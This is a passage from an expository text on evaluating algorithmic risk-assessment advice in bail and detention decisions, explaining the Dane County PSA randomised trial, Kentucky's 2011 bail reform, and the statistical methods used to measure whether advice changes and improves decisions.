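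The racial finding may be partly arithmetic, because a gap in percentage points shrinks when detention rates for both groups fall by the same proportion. Suppose a strict judge detains 60% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants, while a lenient one detains 20% and 15%. The gap is 15 percentage points for the strict judge and 5 for the lenient one, but a Black defendant is a third more likely than a white defendant to be detained by either judge. The lenient judge jails fewer people of both groups, which matters in itself.

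None of this measures the tool's influence on the judges. A judge who releases almost everyone will agree with almost every recommendation to release, even if she ignores the tool. The study provides evidence about what happens when judges release more of the people whom a tool would release. To find out whether the tool caused this, a researcher needs some estimate of *D*(0).

### Recording the decision before and after the advice

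The direct approach is to ask officials for *D*(0) by having them decide before they see the advice, then confirm or change the decision afterward. Brampton's records would then identify the 250 cases in 1,000 in which officers switched. They would also show that officers initially disagreed with the tool in 300 cases and switched to its advice in 250 of them.

Laboratory experiments usually follow this sequence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used a version of it. The review distinguishes the *agreement fraction*, how often a person's decision matches the advice, from the *switch fraction*, how often a person changes an initial decision after seeing the advice. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, many of them recruited online, so the typical switch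 fraction is weak evidence of how judges or police officers respond to advice.

In a working court the method requires software that locks the first decision before it displays the advice. It also requires time, which is scarce in a bail hearing. And the extra step may alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure:

- Officials who know that advice is coming may put little effort into a first answer that does not count. They will then switch more often than they would if they had thought properly, and the tool will look more influential than it is.
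- Officials who have committed themselves may be reluctant to back down, which has the opposite effect.
- Some people change their minds simply because they look at a case twice. A comparison group that reconsiders without any advice would show how many.

Forming a view first can also change how people use the advice. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a suggestion, among the measures that improved reliance. If a court has officials form a view first only during a study, the results may not apply once it goes back to showing the advice at the start.

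Spain could easily test its 95% figure in this way. The officer would complete the form and choose one of the five levels before seeing the program's level. This would isolate the influence of the calculated level, but it would not measure the influence of the form itself, which determines what the officer asks about.

### Withholding the advice at random

A randomised trial estimates *D*(0) from other people's cases. The official sees the advice in a randomly chosen set of cases, and the researcher compares decisions in those cases with decisions in the rest. Officials do not have to record anything extra, and the decisions they make without advice have real consequences. Greiner and colleagues used this design in Dane County.

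Researchers can see a tool's influence on decisions on the day of the hearing, but finding out how released people behave takes much longer. A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* used one year of follow-up data while the research group waited for the second. An authority that wanted to know only whether its officials respond to a tool could have an answer within months, given enough cases.

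The design's weakness is that it reveals only averages. If 60% of people go free with the advice and 60% without it, the advice may have changed nothing, or it may have freed 100 people in every 1,000 and jailed 100 others. Researchers can learn more if they also record the tool's advice in cases where officials do not see it. Suppose Brampton's officers match the tool in 95% of cases with the advice and 70% without it. The advice must have moved at least 25% of decisions into line with the tool. It may also have moved some decisions out of line, but no more than 5%, because only 5% of decisions made with the advice disagree with the tool. Each decision moved out of line must be offset by another moved into line, so the advice changed between 25% and 35% of decisions. For Ashford, where officers match the tool in 95% of cases with or without the advice, the range is 0% to 10%.

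In such a trial, an official who sees the scores in half of her cases may learn what drives them and apply the same reasoning to the other half. The tool then also influences her "unaided" decisions, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning whole courts or whole weeks to one condition reduces this problem but requires many more cases.

Withholding advice to create a control group is sometimes unacceptable. Eticas reports that researchers who considered machine learning for VioGén thought a control group was impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. The objection is strong there because the risk level triggers protection. It is weaker for a bail printout that supplements a hearing which would take place anyway.

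### Varying the score

A third design gives every official a score and varies which score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) used this design in college admissions. A selective American university showed its admissions officers each application with a score from 1 to 10 based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers trained two versions of the model, one on one year of past applications and the other on two. Both versions predicted about equally well, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Chance determined which version's score the officers saw.

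Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which shows that decisions agreed with the scores. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores influenced decisions, but agreement cannot support that inference here. The models were trained on the university's own past decisions, so the scores would track admissions even if every officer had ignored them.

The random comparison tested for influence and found very little. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so a one-point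 rise would still increase admissions by about a quarter.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but discounted modest differences. The experiment also does not show how the officers would have decided without a score, since everyone had one. For example, a tool might change which applications officers read first, regardless of which version produced the score.

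To use this design, a court would need two versions of its tool that are equally defensible and often disagree. Officials would work as usual, without an extra step or a missing printout, so the study would disturb their behaviour less than the other two designs would. No defendant would receive a score from a version known to be worse, but some would be randomly given the less favourable of their two scores, and in a bail court they could lose their liberty as a result. The admissions result may not apply to bail decisions, because the university presented its score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, whereas a bail recommendation is a proposed decision.

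Existing cut-offs can provide similar variation without a lottery. In version 4.0 of VioGén, a score of up to 21.886 points meant low risk and a higher score meant medium risk. The designers set the cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection, so women just below the line faced almost the same estimated danger as women just above it. Officers who formed their own view would have raised many of the cases just below the line. If they left nearly all of them at "low", the program's label determined how much protection those women received. To run this test, a researcher would need the scores and would have to check that officers were not ticking an extra box to push cases over the line.

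## Whether advice improves decisions: the randomised trial

To find out whether advice improves decisions, a researcher has to count errors with and without it, but false positives can never be observed in individual cases. The Dane County trial offers a way around this problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say it is, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

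### How the trial worked

A before-and-after comparison would have been of little use to the county, because any change in missed hearings could have come from its other reforms. The county had recently shortened the wait for a first hearing. During the trial, it stopped requiring every released defendant to take drug tests and began sending compulsory text reminders to people under supervision.

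The last digit of the case number determined whether a case got the advice. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence as they came in. In even-numbered cases the assessors printed the PSA report, and in odd-numbered cases their software blocked printing. The court clerk usually read the number aloud, so everyone in the room could check that a printout was there when it should have been. Assignment by odd and even numbers is not truly random, but no county official could suggest to Greiner and colleagues a way to manipulate it. The two groups were also similar, with average ages of 33.8 and 33.6 and a felony charge in about 70% of the cases in each.

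Commissioner Jason Hanson heard the vast majority of the cases, and the statistical papers call him "the judge". In even-numbered cases, he and the lawyers had the printout as well as the usual information. He told the researchers that he looked first at the FTA score and any recent missed hearings, then at whether another case was pending, then at the NCA score. He paid less attention to the framework's recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence.

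Hanson still liked the tool and believed it improved his decisions. In December 2019, Greiner asked what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new arrests or time in jail, and Hanson replied that he would be "astonished".

Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analyses used only the first year of cases and followed each for one year. Imai and colleagues kept only each person's first hearing in the study period, which left 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the same number of cases. In their data, 18% of people missed a court date (against about 29% reported by Imai and colleagues), 25% had a new arrest (against about 28%) and 5% had a new arrest for a violent crime (against about 6%). Ben-Michael and colleagues call their data "slightly updated", which hardly explains a drop of more than a third in missed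 court dates, so the results for that outcome need the most caution.

### Agreement with and without the printout

The assessors calculated a recommendation in every case, even when nobody in court saw it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
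| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Total cases** | **943** | **948** |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Without the printout, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 659 of 943 cases, or roughly 70%, because both concerned the same people and rested partly on the same facts. With the printout, they matched in 75.5% of cases. The printout's net effect on agreement was therefore about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 2 points or nearly as high as 10. Some reviews mistakenly present the 70% as the share of cases in which the judge followed the advice, although he received no advice in those cases.

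The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, but the printout shifted his decisions towards the tool's recommendations, both for signature bonds and for cash bail. When the tool recommended a signature bond, he ordered one in 85.1% of cases without the printout and 88.6% with it. When the tool recommended cash bail, he required it in 43.3% of cases without the printout and 51.6% with it, so he still rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations he saw.

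The 5.6% is a minimum, since some decisions may have moved away from the recommendation. Greiner and colleagues also found that types and amounts of bail varied less when the printout was available, though more uniform decisions can still be wrong.

### How randomisation gets round the missing outcomes

To judge whether the changed decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues give each way of deciding a *classification risk*:

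*R* = FN + *w* × FP

FN is the share of all cases that are false negatives, FP is the share that are false positives, and both depend on what the person would do if released on a signature bond. The weight *w* is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a release that ends in harm. If *w* is 1, the two errors count equally and *R* is the error rate. If *w* is 2, one needless cash bail is as bad as two harmful releases.

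Because of the selective labels problem, a researcher can count the false negatives but not the false positives, and so cannot calculate *R* for either group. The difference in *R* between the groups is another matter:

1. A person who would be harmless on a signature bond gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release, or cash bail, which is a false positive. Correct releases and false positives together make up the harmless share of the group.
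2. The case number determined who was in which group, so the harmless share is the same in both, apart from the luck of the draw.
3. If the printout reduces correct releases by some amount, it must increase false positives by the same amount.
4. The court's records contain the correct releases. The change in *R* is therefore the change in false negatives minus *w* times the change in correct releases, and both can be counted.

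In the following invented example, each group has 1,000 cases. Without the printout the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 offend. With it he releases 720, of whom 135 offend. The letter *h* stands for the unknown number of harmless people who get cash bail in the first group.

| | Without printout | With printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offends (false negative) | 150 | 135 | −15 |
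| Released and does not offend (correct release) | 600 | 585 | −15 |
| Cash bail, would not have offended (false positive) | *h* | *h* + 15 | +15 |
| Cash bail, would have offended (correct restriction) | 250 − *h* | 265 − *h* | +15 |
| **All errors** | **150 + *h*** | **150 + *h*** | **0** |

The first group has 600 + *h* harmless people, so the second must have the same number. Since only 585 harmless people in the second group were released, the remaining *h* + 15 got cash bail. False positives therefore rise by 15, whatever the value of *h*. Thirty more people face cash bail, half of them needlessly, and the total number of errors does not change.

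Whether that trade is acceptable depends on *w*. At a weight of 2, the printout does harm, because the 15 extra false positives count double and outweigh the 15 false negatives avoided. At a weight of 0.5, it helps. In general, asking more people for cash lowers *R* only if more than *w*/(1 + *w*) of them would otherwise have offended. With equal weights, that means more than half, which is a high bar in a county where about a quarter of people have a new arrest.

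### What the interim data showed

The same calculation works on the counts that Imai and colleagues published. These are the changes per 1,000 cases when the judge had the printout:

| Outcome | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +1.9 | +5.9 | +7.8 |
| New arrest | −10.7 | −6.7 | −17.4 |
| New violent arrest | +8.2 | +12.2 | +20.4 |

Errors rise slightly for two outcomes and fall for the third. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the updated data, adjusted for background facts such as age and criminal history, and found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors for any outcome. They also looked for the best rule for when to show the printout, using new arrests as the outcome. The rule was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and it lowered the error rate by just one percentage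 point compared with never showing it.

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. A plain comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way for missed court dates and new arrests, or 70 cases per 1,000. If the printout changed only the 5.6% of decisions that the agreement rates imply, and every change corrected an error, errors would fall by 56 per 1,000, and this improvement could still fail to reach statistical significance in the interim data. The lack of a significant effect is therefore good evidence against a large gain or loss, but weak evidence against a small one.

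Greiner and colleagues, who kept repeat arrests and so had 2,262 cases, also found no significant difference in missed court dates, new arrests or days in jail. Their main method was a *permutation test*, which starts by assuming that every case would have turned out the same with or without the printout. A computer then split the cases into two new groups at random, thousands of times, and recorded the difference between the groups each time. The real difference counts as significant if fewer than 5% of these artificial differences are at least as large, because chance is then a poor explanation for it.

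### The tool deciding alone

No group in the trial had the tool make the decision, but the tool's recommendation was available for every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could examine how many errors a court would make if it always followed its recommendations. The tool and the judge make the same errors when they agree, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree. In 20.7% of the cases without a printout, the judge ordered a signature bond where the tool would have required cash, and those people's outcomes are on record. In another 9.4%, the judge required cash where the tool would have ordered a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

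If 1,000 cases include 207 disagreements of the first kind and 94 of the second, and a quarter of the defendants in the first group offend, the tool is right about 52 of them and wrong about 155. That is 103 more errors than the judge makes. The gap shrinks to 9 if all 94 defendants in the second group would have behaved well, because the judge was then wrong about every one, and it grows to 197 if all 94 would have offended.

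The true figure is between 9 and 197. Statisticians call these limits *bounds*, and narrowing them requires more data or an assumption about the 94 people. In this example, even the most favourable limit is unfavourable to the tool. The trial's second group provides some of the missing data. People for whom the tool recommends a signature bond are alike in both groups, and the judge released more of them when he had the printout, so fewer of their outcomes are missing.

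In the real data, the tool on its own would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, while false negatives did not clearly differ. The tool's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was violent crime. When false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, a later analysis in the paper does not support the introduction's claim that the same was true for missed court dates.

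The researchers later estimated which values of *w* would lead someone to prefer the unaided judge. For missed court dates, these are values of 1.63 or more. Someone who thinks a needless cash bail is twice as bad as a missed court date should therefore prefer the judge, but the result is uncertain for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the judge is preferable even if a needless cash bail is only slightly more than a third as bad as a violent crime. Many people would set the weight far lower. If a violent crime is 20 times as bad as a needless cash bail, *w* is 0.05, and the result is again uncertain. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the tool.

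The tool performs poorly partly because it recommends cash bail more often than the judge imposes it, in 36% of cases compared with 25%. The choice of outcome also counts against the tool. When the researchers judge decisions by violent crime alone, cash bail counts as a false positive for someone who would have missed every hearing but hurt nobody. The framework combines all three risks, so testing it against only the rarest is bound to make it look harsh. The judge also had to consider the other risks, but this measure penalises him less because he imposed cash bail less often.

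Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model. They gave it the facts that feed the PSA, told it to act as a judge in Dane County, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on cash bail with an explanation. It was also harsher than the judge and produced substantially more false positives. The model was not given the affidavit or the lawyers' arguments, and the researchers report results for only one set of instructions. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model did not beat the judge with those few facts, but not how a newer model with the full case file would do.

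### The final results

The full trial covered all 30 months of cases, with a two-year follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with an NCA score of 5, the score that Cole, the invented defendant, received, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% got one with it. The difference was mostly people getting cash bail of up to $500 instead.

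Outcomes were nearly the same with and without the printout. A new arrest followed in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it. Arrests for violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Danser and colleagues conclude that the printout "simply had no effect" on these outcomes. That is a little too strong, because their summary gives no margins of error and they could have missed a small effect. Still, the county did not get the visible improvements it had hoped for.

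The researchers offer two explanations but call both uncertain. One is that the PSA did not rank people well in Dane County. Among those who spent at least one day out of jail, people with high failure-to-appear (FTA) scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Selective labels may have narrowed this difference. If the commissioner's bail kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those released would be less risky than their scores suggest.

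The other explanation is that cash bail itself has little effect, so even excellent advice about who should have to pay it would not have prevented many crimes or missed hearings.

### Whom cash bail can affect

The second explanation requires both potential outcomes, *Y*(0) on a signature bond and *Y*(1) under cash bail. Imai and colleagues use the pair to sort people into *principal strata*, groups defined by how a person would behave under each decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues list three:

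| Stratum | On a signature bond | Under cash bail | What cash bail achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | Offends | Does not offend | Prevents the offence |
| Risky | Offends | Offends | Nothing |
| Safe | Does not offend | Does not offend | Nothing |

Nobody can tell for certain which stratum a person belongs to, because each person gets only one decision. Researchers can estimate the size of the strata, but this requires stronger assumptions than comparing error rates does. The three-way scheme already includes one such assumption, that nobody would offend only if they got cash bail. This may be false, because someone who loses a job while waiting in jail for the money could turn to theft after getting out.

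A weakness of error rates based on *Y*(0) alone is that they classify cash bail for someone in the "risky" stratum as correct, even though that person offends anyway. A judge could therefore lower his error rate without preventing any crime.

Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County would offend or miss court if released on a signature bond but not if given, for example, low cash bail. In 1,000 cases, even an adviser with perfect foresight could therefore prevent harm in at most about 50, and the commissioner was presumably already requiring cash in some of those. Most of the decisions the printout changed would then involve people whose behaviour did not depend on the decision.

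This would explain why a visible shift in bail decisions had no visible effect on new arrests. But the 5% is an estimate for one county, and the comparison with low cash bail does not measure the effect of holding someone until trial, which prevents them from missing a hearing by staying at home.

### How well the assumptions hold

The comparison of error rates assumes that the printout in one case does not affect the decision in another. Hanson gave the researchers a reason to doubt this. He thought that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout. He could seldom be sure, because the assessors searched more records than he could. To the extent that he acted on correct guesses, the trial understates the tool's influence.

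Repeat arrests caused a related problem, because the same person could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. The statistical papers avoid this by keeping only each person's first case, but that doesn't address what Hanson learned from other defendants.

The comparison also assumes that the printout affects a person's behaviour only through the bail decision. Defendants should therefore not know whether the judge has it, because knowing could change what they do. But Hanson ordinarily mentioned the printout when he announced a decision, and an assessor often did so if he forgot. Commissioner Asmus also named the assessment at the hearing that PBS Wisconsin described. These remarks seem unlikely to have changed whether many people came to court.

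A more serious difficulty is that the pretrial office used the framework to set supervision levels only in cases with a printout, and used its own judgement in the rest. Supervision may well affect whether people come to court, so the printout could change outcomes even if every bail decision stayed the same.

Suppose the commissioner decides all 1,000 cases identically in both groups, but better-chosen supervision stops 10 of the released people in the printout group from offending. False negatives fall by 10 and correct releases rise by 10. Under the method, the extra correct releases imply that false positives have also fallen by 10, so the commissioner appears to have made 20 fewer errors. Worse-chosen supervision would make the commissioner appear to have made more errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave conditions of release out of their analysis, so they cannot separate the effect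 of the commissioner's decisions from the effect of supervision.

The final report's comparison of outcomes does not have this weakness. It measures the total effect of making the printout available, including any change in the quality of supervision or in what the lawyers argued. That total is more useful to a county deciding whether to keep the tool, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect on the commissioner's judgement.

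Some outcomes were also missing for reasons unrelated to bail. For the interim analysis, the researchers could not see arrests outside Wisconsin, or arrests in other Wisconsin counties that prosecutors did not pursue. They left out about 240 cases with no recorded ending while they investigated the records. Missing arrests should be about equally common in both groups, so they are more likely to hide a small effect than to create a false one.

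More cases would reduce the role of chance, but they would not make up for having essentially one decision maker. Hanson was in some respects an unusual person to test the tool on. He was enthusiastic about the scores but sceptical of the recommendation, and he already considered most of the same factors. The printout may add little for an official like him. A less experienced commissioner might gain more from it, or might follow it into more needless cash bail, but the trial provides no evidence either way.

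### Trials in other places

Randomised studies of bail advice predate the PSA. Imai and colleagues mention the Manhattan Bail Project and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment, which tested the effects of bail guidelines on judges' decisions several decades ago. Those guidelines did not come from an algorithmic risk score, so the experiments do not show how judges respond to one.

The research group that ran the Dane County trial has started others. Greiner and colleagues report three in another state, which assign the printout by the arrestee's identification number instead of the case number. A person who is arrested again therefore stays in the same group, although the judge can still learn the formula from other people's printouts. In Iowa, officials in Polk and Linn counties worked with the researchers to plan a trial with two years of randomisation and two years of follow-up.

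These trials matter because they involve other judges and other rules for turning scores into recommendations. They may also test the tool under less favourable conditions. Greiner and colleagues praise Dane County's training and record-keeping, and say their experience in other counties differed in many ways. Poor implementation is therefore unlikely to explain the Dane County result, but it could explain results elsewhere. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues were still investigating whether their two explanations held in other places, and promised the county combined results later.

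Dane County extended its use of the tool before it heard the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

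## Effects of predictions, effects of recommendations, and how long they last

The Dane County printout contained both risk scores and a recommendation. The trial tested the whole sheet, so it cannot separate the effect of showing the commissioner an NCA score of 5 from the effect of recommending cash bail. Anyone designing a tool needs to know the difference. A county could leave out the recommendation if the scores account for most of the effect, but if the recommendation does, the score at which the tool starts recommending cash bail may matter more than the formula used to calculate the scores.

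To separate the effects of predictions from those of recommendations, a researcher needs some decisions made with scores alone and others made with scores and a recommendation. Judges in Kentucky made both kinds, because a new law in June 2011 attached recommendations to risk levels that they could already hear. Nobody randomised the change, so researchers had to find comparison cases in other ways.

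### Learning from a reform that nobody randomised

Suppose a state starts to recommend release without money bail for everyone with a risk score below 10. The table shows how often judges release people on those terms.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 10 (recommendation introduced) | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Score of 10 or more (no recommendation) | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

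A *before-and-after* comparison attributes all 15 points to the reform. It assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed at 40%, which is wrong if, for example, the jail was filling up or judges were already growing more lenient.

A *difference-in-differences* comparison subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, which leaves 10 points. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the reform, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before it. The assumption fails if something else happens at the same time as the reform and affects only one group.

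A *regression discontinuity* compares people just above and just below the cut-off. If judges release 38% of people with a score of 9 and 26% of people with a score of 10, the change in recommendation appears to lower the release rate by 12 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the decision. The assumption fails if something else changes at the cut-off, such as a label that goes from "moderate" to "high".

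With data from before the reform, the researcher can subtract any gap that already existed at that line. If that gap was 5 points, 7 points remain. This *difference-in-discontinuities* comparison assumes that anything else that changes at the line had the same effect in both periods.

The estimates of 10 and 7 points could both be right. The difference-in-differences estimate is an average for everyone who scored below 10, while the estimate from the cut-off covers only people who scored close to it.

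### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. After an arrest, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer called a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the point total. The judge decided in a few minutes, without the defendant present and before any prosecutor had reviewed the charge.

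House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, made the risk level a compulsory part of these calls and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The law recommended release without money bail in far more cases than judges had been granting it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, while judges had been granting such release, which she calls "lenient bail", in only 32%. The legislature's recommendation covered scores below 14. With the same formula, a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4.

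Albright examined more than 130,000 first bail decisions between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. Kentucky adjusted its formula at the start of that period and replaced it with the PSA at the end, so the same answers produced the same level throughout. Another provision of the bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could have changed the mix of people who came before judges, so she excluded the affected offences.

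The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about 50% over the starting rate of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points for people with a score of 0, who started at 60%, and 10.1 for people with a score of 13, who started at 18%.

The test for parallel trends is weak because the data cover less than three months before the reform. Still, a gradual change in judges' attitudes is unlikely to explain a sudden jump that occurred when the law took effect and only in cases where the recommendation applied.

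Even after the jump, judges required money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants in more than half of cases. The reform had changed about one decision in seven, but anyone looking only at the agreement rate would have concluded that judges were ignoring the recommendation.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

The 50% figure may still combine the effect of the score with the effect of the recommendation. Any judge who had never asked about the risk level before June 2011 would have started receiving both at once. The court data do not record what officers and judges discussed, so Albright inferred it from the two cut-offs on the scale. The table shows how much more often people just below each cut-off received lenient bail than people just above it.

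| Cut-off | What differs across the line | Gap before reform | Gap after reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / moderate | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate / high | The label, the share of people with a felony record and, after the reform, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. At the low/moderate line, people on both sides get the same recommendation after the reform and none before it. The gap of 9.9 points is therefore the effect of the label when every judge hears it. Before the reform the gap was 7.9 points, or 80% of that, which suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases.
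2. At the moderate/high line, the gap grew by 6.2 points when the recommendation arrived. Only 16% of people just above the line received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.
3. Part of the 6.2 points may come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time. Before the reform, the label, used in 80% of cases, and the difference in felony records together produced a gap of 6.5 points. If felony records contributed nothing, the label's full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points.
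4. Judges newly heard the label in 20% of cases, so it accounts for at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points, of the growth. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase in lenient bail of 30 to 40% for people near the line.

The calculation assumes that judges used the level equally often at both lines, and that judges who had ignored it would respond to it like those who had used it. It also treats each gap as exactly known, but the gaps from before the reform are based on a few weeks of cases, and the 2.0-point difference used to derive the 80% is not statistically significant. Judges may always have used the level, or may have used it much less than 80% of the time. The recommendation's effect is therefore more uncertain than the range of 30 to 40% suggests.

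The table also shows that judges responded to the prediction, at least in the simplified form in which they heard it. One extra point on the scale, just enough to change "low" to "moderate", reduced people's chance of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points, although their underlying risk was almost the same.

Albright also ran a simpler check that does not depend on the 80%. She looked at the 7% of cases in which people were charged with a misdemeanour and had no risk factors, such as missed hearings, pending cases or convictions. Any judge can tell that these people are low risk, so hearing the risk level adds almost nothing, and a change in their bail should come from the recommendation alone. Before the reform, 66% of them received lenient bail and judges demanded money from the rest. The lenient share rose by about 15 percentage points after the reform.

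### Beliefs or blame

Albright compares two explanations for why a judge would follow a recommendation that contains no new information about the defendant. The recommendation may change what the judge believes about the defendant's behaviour, or it may reduce the blame the judge can expect if a release goes wrong.

Her model gives each bail decision an expected cost to the judge. For lenient bail, this is *p* × *m*, where *p* is the chance that the person misses court or is arrested again, and *m* is the criticism the judge would then face. For money bail, it is *q* × *d*, where *q* is the chance that the person stays in jail and *d* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. If a person pays money bail and then offends, the judge faces no blame in the model, because she appears to have been suitably strict. The judge chooses lenient bail when *p* × *m* is less than *q* × *d*.

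In a hypothetical case, *p* is 0.2 and *m* is 10, so the judge's expected loss from lenient bail is 2. If *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 3, her expected loss from money bail is 1.5, so she demands money. The legislature then recommends lenient bail. Because the judge can now point to the law if the defendant offends, *m* falls to 6. Her expected loss from lenient bail falls to 1.2, and she chooses it even though her estimate of the risk, *p*, has not changed.

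Kentucky allows a test of whether recommendations only inform judges or also reduce the blame they face, because judges there could already hear the risk level. The recommendation told them only that the level was low or moderate. If recommendations worked purely by informing judges, those who already knew the level would have had no reason to change their decisions. If recommendations reduce blame, lenient bail should become more common for low- and moderate-risk cases and stay the same for high-risk ones, which is what Albright found.

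The result is clearer evidence against the pure information theory than for blame, and Albright claims only that it is consistent with reduced liability. Judges may instead have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or they may have preferred not to give a reason. Either motive would make money bail less attractive without making releases any safer for the judge's career.

A recommendation may also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that recommended sentences that were too high or too low because of calculation errors still affected the sentences judges passed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study as evidence of anchoring.

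A modified version of the information theory could still be true. A judge cannot tell from the label "moderate" how likely a person is to offend, so a judge who hears that the legislature considers moderate-risk people fit for release might decide that they are safer than she had assumed. This explanation is less plausible for the misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, where bail also changed.

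A sharper test of the blame theory would compare judges who have more to lose from a bad release with judges who have less, which the Kentucky study does not do. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches. If recommendations work by protecting judges from blame, a recommendation to release should affect a judge who faces voters next month differently from one with years left in office.

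Anecdotes suggest that blame matters to some officials. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a killing, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Recommendations to release may protect lenient officials, but the Milwaukee case suggests that recommendations to detain would expose them to more blame. Kentucky made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so its experience can't be used to estimate how strongly a harsh recommendation would influence judges.

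*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) sets out the general theory. In its model, as Albright describes it, a recommendation can change the decision maker's preferences as well as their beliefs. A designer could use this deliberately. For example, if judges detain too many people because they fear blame, a recommendation to release could bring their incentives closer to what the public wants. But the designer would need to know better than the judge how bad each kind of error is. The model shows only that such effects are possible, and measuring their size requires data.

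Laboratory studies mostly leave out the pressure that officials may feel from voters or superiors to follow a recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. These participants faced no such pressure, so even a perfect laboratory estimate of how advice changes predictions could understate a recommendation's effect in court.

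### Immigration detention

If adding a recommendation to release makes officials more lenient, removing one should make them harsher. Something like this happened at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers use a risk assessment to help decide whether to detain people facing deportation. Albright reports that David Hausman, in a 2024 working paper, found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release.

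ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time. Officers who released fewer people may have been responding to the missing recommendation, to higher risk ratings or to both, and the study cannot separate these effects. Its result is similar in size to Kentucky's, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of recommendations alone.

The setting also differs in ways that make the blame theory more plausible and harder to test. An ICE officer, unlike a Kentucky judge, works for the agency that writes the recommendations. When the agency stops recommending release, officers may lose protection from blame, but they may also take the change as an instruction from their employer.

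### Easier bail and actual release

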